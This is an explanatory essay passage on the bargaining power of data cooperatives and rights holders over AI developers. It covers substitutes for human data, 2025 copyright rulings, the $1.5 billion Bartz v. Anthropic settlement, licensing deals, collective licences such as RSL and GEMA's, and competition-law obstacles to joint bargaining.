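Members of a data cooperative who go on strike can't take back data that a developer has already copied. Vincent and colleagues noted in 2020 that strikes over old data depend on rules that force companies to delete it and retrain their models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete the face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures, but such orders are rare. Without a deletion order, the voice assistant keeps working even after every speaker has left the cooperative, and the developer needs the cooperative again only to build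 something new.

Developers can also use models to write training material, called synthetic data. A model can turn one page of a chemistry textbook into hundreds of exercises with worked answers. Developers still need some original material, because a model can't reliably write about things it has never encountered and may pass on its own mistakes, but they need much less than if people had to write every exercise.

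For some tasks, a developer needs hardly any examples from people. If a computer can check the answers, as it can for many problems in mathematics and programming, a model can try each problem repeatedly and learn from the attempts that succeed. DeepSeek trained a version of its R1 model this way in January 2025, without first giving the model worked solutions. The model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71%. A union of mathematics tutors who withheld their explanations would have had little effect on that training, but a union of counsellors might have more effect on a counselling model, because no program can tell whether a reply is right.

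The largest developers also get data from their own users. Mayer-Schönberger (2025) describes how Google trained its spellchecker on billions of its users' typing errors, which no competitor could match. This "feedback effect" most benefits the companies that already have the most users. In 2025, Anthropic also began training on consumers' conversations with Claude unless they opted out.

Opting out is easy, but a strike would need a very large number of users. QuitGPT, a boycott of OpenAI in early 2026, claimed 1.5 million participants, according to *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution*. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, so even if every participant left, OpenAI lost conversations from about 0.2% of its users. The lost subscriptions and bad publicity probably mattered more, as the MovieLens simulations of a boycott suggest.

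Finally, a developer can pay people to create the data it needs. The recruitment company Mercor reported in October 2025 that it was paying experts such as doctors, lawyers and bankers a total of more than $1.5 million a day to write and grade material for AI developers. Some of these experts are paid well, but each signs a separate contract, and their fees limit what a cooperative of similar experts can charge.

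All of these substitutes are easier to use for developers with the most computing power and talent, which critics of ownership rules see as the real sources of developers' power. A data strike might therefore hurt the leading developers less than the smaller rivals that threaten them.

### Where data stays scarce

Developers still want some data that they can't easily copy or produce. *From scraping to ethical sharing* (2026) reports that industry leaders have warned of "peak data", a point at which good new material runs short. The *Short Guide* argues that when developers turn to licensed and synthetic data, "it just pushes leverage toward scarce data".

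Health records are an example. Privacy law keeps them off the open web, and a developer can't infer from textbooks how thousands of patients with a rare disease responded to a drug. If thirty hospitals treat most of those patients, the hospitals could bargain together, and a developer would have no comparable source of data. But the hospitals would do the bargaining, because they hold the records. Patients would have a say only if the hospitals needed their consent, or if the patients had pooled their own copies, as MIDATA's users do.

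Specialist work is scarce for a different reason, which is that few people can do it well. As people use AI for more jobs, developers need examples from fields such as repairing old lifts or reading a particular kind of medical scan. The *Short Guide* suggests that such a field might have only ten true experts, and that ten people can organise far more easily than ten million. These experts may have even more influence over testing than over training, because a developer can't credibly sell a lift-repair system if no lift expert will confirm that it works.

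The experiment with 1,158 news sites suggests that news is replaceable as training material, but a chatbot also has to look up current articles to answer questions about recent events. A publisher that withdraws can't remove its old articles from a trained model, but it can withhold new ones. In *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint*, guywj argues more generally that the supplier of a one-off dataset loses its leverage when the training run ends, whereas a supplier of fresh data can stop at any time. *The Editor and the Algorithm* found something similar in personal recommendations, where extra data about a person soon stopped helping but out-of-date data quickly made the results worse.

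Publishers have trouble using this advantage against Google, because Google uses the same program to collect pages for its search results and for the AI summaries above them. A newspaper that blocks the program disappears from search. In January 2026 Britain's competition authority proposed that Google let publishers opt out of the summaries while staying in the search results.

### What the courts have decided

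A group has more bargaining power if a developer needs permission to use its members' work. In the first major rulings, all in 2025, judges disagreed about whether developers need that permission.

| Case | Court | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Federal court in Delaware, February | Ross could not copy a rival's legal notes to build a competing search tool |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Federal court in California, June | Training on books was lawful, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not |
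| Kadrey v. Meta | Federal court in California, June | Meta won, because the authors had too little evidence of harm to their market |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI | High Court in London, November | An AI model that stores no copies of pictures is not itself an infringing copy |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | Regional court in Munich, November | OpenAI infringed copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorised |

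The American cases depend on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider several factors, including whether the new use has a different purpose from the original and whether it harms the original's market. In Bartz, Judge William Alsup thought training a chatbot was fair use because it was so different from selling a book. In the Meta case, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for the company but wrote that training without permission would often be illegal, since a model could flood the market with competing books, so authors with better evidence might win.

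The Delaware case didn't involve a chatbot, and Ross appealed. In the London case, Getty had dropped its main complaint about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. Any national group of rights holders could face the same problem, since developers can choose where to train.

Copyright protects writing, pictures and music better than most of the data that cooperatives hold. Nobody has a copyright in the fact that a taxi trip took twenty minutes or that a patient's blood pressure fell, so groups like Driver's Seat have to rely on privacy law, contracts or secrecy.

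### The $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic settled the Bartz case for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and owners had filed claims for about 91% of them, AP (2026) reported. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* puts the lawyers' fees at about $101.5 million, or nearly 7% of the settlement. The judge rejected objections that authors were getting too little and the lawyers too much, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

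The first payments, due in the week of 23 November, came to $2,203.56 a book, or about 70% of each award. Self-published authors who own their rights keep all of it. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* that authors with a traditional publisher get half by default. That is about $1,100 now and $1,600 in total.

Most of the books in the pirate collections earned their authors nothing. Faisal reports more than seven million downloads. The settlement left out duplicates and books whose owners had not registered them in time with the US Copyright Office.

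Anthropic can afford the full $1.5 billion payment, which equals about 1.3% of the $117 billion it expected to keep from its share sales. The last $450 million fell due because of the company's stock market listing, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

The authors' leverage came from the law on damages rather than the scarcity of their books. American courts can award between $750 and $150,000 for each registered work that someone has copied illegally, depending on how deliberate the copying was. For 482,000 books, the total could be anywhere from $362 million to $72 billion, which gave the developer a strong reason to avoid a jury trial. But under the same judge's ruling, a developer that buys a second-hand copy for $10, scans it and trains on it doesn't need the author's permission and owes the author nothing.

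The class action also avoided the problem of recruiting members. In an American class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and those who do nothing remain in the group. According to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, owners had until 9 February 2026 to exclude themselves. The group therefore began with nearly complete coverage of the eligible books, which no data cooperative has achieved by asking people to join. But this arrangement gave most members little control, because three authors and their lawyers negotiated for everybody and the others could only accept, object or leave.

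### Other payments

Licensing deals are also small next to developers' revenue.

| Payment | Amount | Who received it | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI to News Corp | About $50 million a year | The publisher | About 0.4% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue |
| Amazon to the *New York Times* | $20 million to $25 million a year | The publisher | Less than 0.01% of Amazon's revenue |
| Microsoft to HarperCollins | $5,000 a book | Half to the publisher, half to the author | Authors could refuse |

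Developers pay these amounts partly to avoid lawsuits and partly to get articles in a convenient form, so the amounts don't measure what the material is worth to them. The prices would also be different if courts required permission. Still, the payments show that companies with large archives can get paid on their own. Freelancers and small websites can't, and collective licences are meant for them.

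### Collective licences

A group of internet companies and publishers launched Really Simple Licensing (RSL) in September 2025. It lets a website state its terms in a form that a program can read. A recipe site might let search engines in for free but charge AI developers each time they copy a page, or each time a chatbot uses one in an answer. Reddit, Yahoo and Medium were among the first supporters. A related nonprofit, the RSL Collective, offers to negotiate on behalf of all the sites that join and to pass the royalties on to them.

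No large AI developer had agreed to follow the standard when it launched. A developer that ignores it may be sued, though the outcome is uncertain in the United States. Companies such as Cloudflare, which deliver web pages for millions of sites, can also block unlicensed programs. This stops direct copying, but a developer can still copy the text from other sites that have republished it.

In April 2025, Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency and organisations that represent authors and publishers announced a licence for AI training. The agency already collects fees from schools and businesses that photocopy or scan books, and shares the money among the copyright owners. The new licence is designed for authors and publishers who can't negotiate with a developer themselves, and they would choose whether to include their work. As with RSL, developers can choose whether to buy the licence, and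 a developer that trains its models abroad may decide it doesn't need one.

Music has gone further because its collecting societies are old, large and used to suing. Musicians joined them long before AI, to collect fees from radio stations and concert halls. GEMA, which won the Munich case, represents around 100,000 German composers, songwriters and music publishers. It had already proposed that developers of music generators pay 30% of their net income. Its Swedish counterpart, Stim, introduced a collective licence in September 2025 and signed the startup Songfox as the first customer.

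### Competition law

The voice-recording cooperative also faces a legal problem. Its members are independent sellers of similar goods, and independent sellers who agree on a price usually break competition law. Employees may bargain through a union because the law exempts them, but people who license recordings in their spare time are not employees. Vincent and colleagues think fear of prosecution could stop groups from organising at all.

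The cooperative would have a reasonable defence. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled that the whole-catalogue licences sold by two American music societies, ASCAP and BMI, were not automatically illegal, partly because the full catalogue was a product no songwriter could offer alone. A pool of 100,000 recordings is a similar product. But the voice cooperative needs an exclusive mandate and nearly complete coverage, which make it look more like a cartel, whereas ASCAP and BMI members could still license their songs directly.

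In 1922 Congress made an exception to antitrust law that allowed farmers to sell their crops jointly through cooperatives. Bills introduced in 2021 and 2023 would have let news publishers bargain together with the largest platforms, and another 2023 bill would have let small musicians do the same with streaming services and AI developers, but none of them passed.

Vincent and colleagues ask regulators for a safe harbour, but also mention that American states could act alone. Under a rule called Parker immunity, federal antitrust law does not apply to conduct that a state has clearly authorised and actively supervises. California could, for example, set up a board to approve the terms that a data cooperative negotiates. A developer might then question whether one state should decide the price of data from the whole country.

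The European Commission said in 2022 that it would not act against self-employed people who work alone and bargain together over their working conditions with a much larger company. This may help a freelance translator who regularly supplies a developer, but probably not someone who merely owns a voice. Since 2021, Australia has allowed small businesses to negotiate as a group after filing a short notice, but the exemption does not cover a joint refusal to deal, so the group has little leverage over the buyer.

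Organizations that are allowed to bargain jointly often lose the right to refuse a license. The American music-licensing societies ASCAP and BMI have operated since 1941 under court orders that require them to license anyone who applies, and a judge sets the fee if the parties can't agree. German law also obliges GEMA, the country's music-licensing society, to license on reasonable terms. These rules prevent a monopoly from abusing its position, but they also mean that a society can't refuse a developer it considers reckless and can only charge it. If lawmakers applied the same rules to data cooperatives, members would gain income but lose the power to refuse, which is their main way of influencing what developers do.

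### Whether anyone won a say

Most of the agreements so far are about money. In the Bartz settlement, Anthropic also agreed to destroy its pirated files, but the authors gained no influence over how it trains or sells Claude. The HarperCollins deal let each author decline to take part and limited how much of a book the model could reproduce, but these controls cover only the author's own text.

*Flywheels and Bargaining Power* describes hypothetical pools of voluntarily given data whose contributors could demand that a developer follow certain policies on openness or safety. The data's value to the developer limits what they can obtain. The voice recordings are worth at most $9.9 million to the developer. If the cooperative asks it not to clone voices, and cloning would have earned $2 million, the developer may well agree. If the cooperative asks it to delay a new model for three months,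 at a cost of $2 billion, the developer will do without the recordings. A group can therefore win conditions on the use of its own data fairly easily, but it can influence a company's largest decisions only if the company could hardly operate without that data.

Record companies have been in that position with developers of music generators. In October 2025, Universal Music settled with the developer Udio, which agreed to build a new service on licensed music and stopped users from downloading songs from its platform. A month later, Warner Music settled with Suno, which promised to restrict downloads and to retire its existing models once it had replacements trained on licensed music. In both cases, rights holders changed how developers build their models and what people can do with them. Universal, Warner and Sony together control about two thirds of the recorded music market, and a music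 generator isn't a viable business without lawful access to music. The developer of a general chatbot, by contrast, could drop songs altogether and lose few customers.

The record companies negotiated these terms without a vote by musicians. Under both deals, artists can choose whether the services may use their voices or songs in certain ways. Hollywood's screenwriters had more direct control in 2023, when they struck for nearly five months and won limits on how studios may use AI to write scripts. But they bargained with their employers, not with the companies that build the models, and they withheld their work rather than their data.
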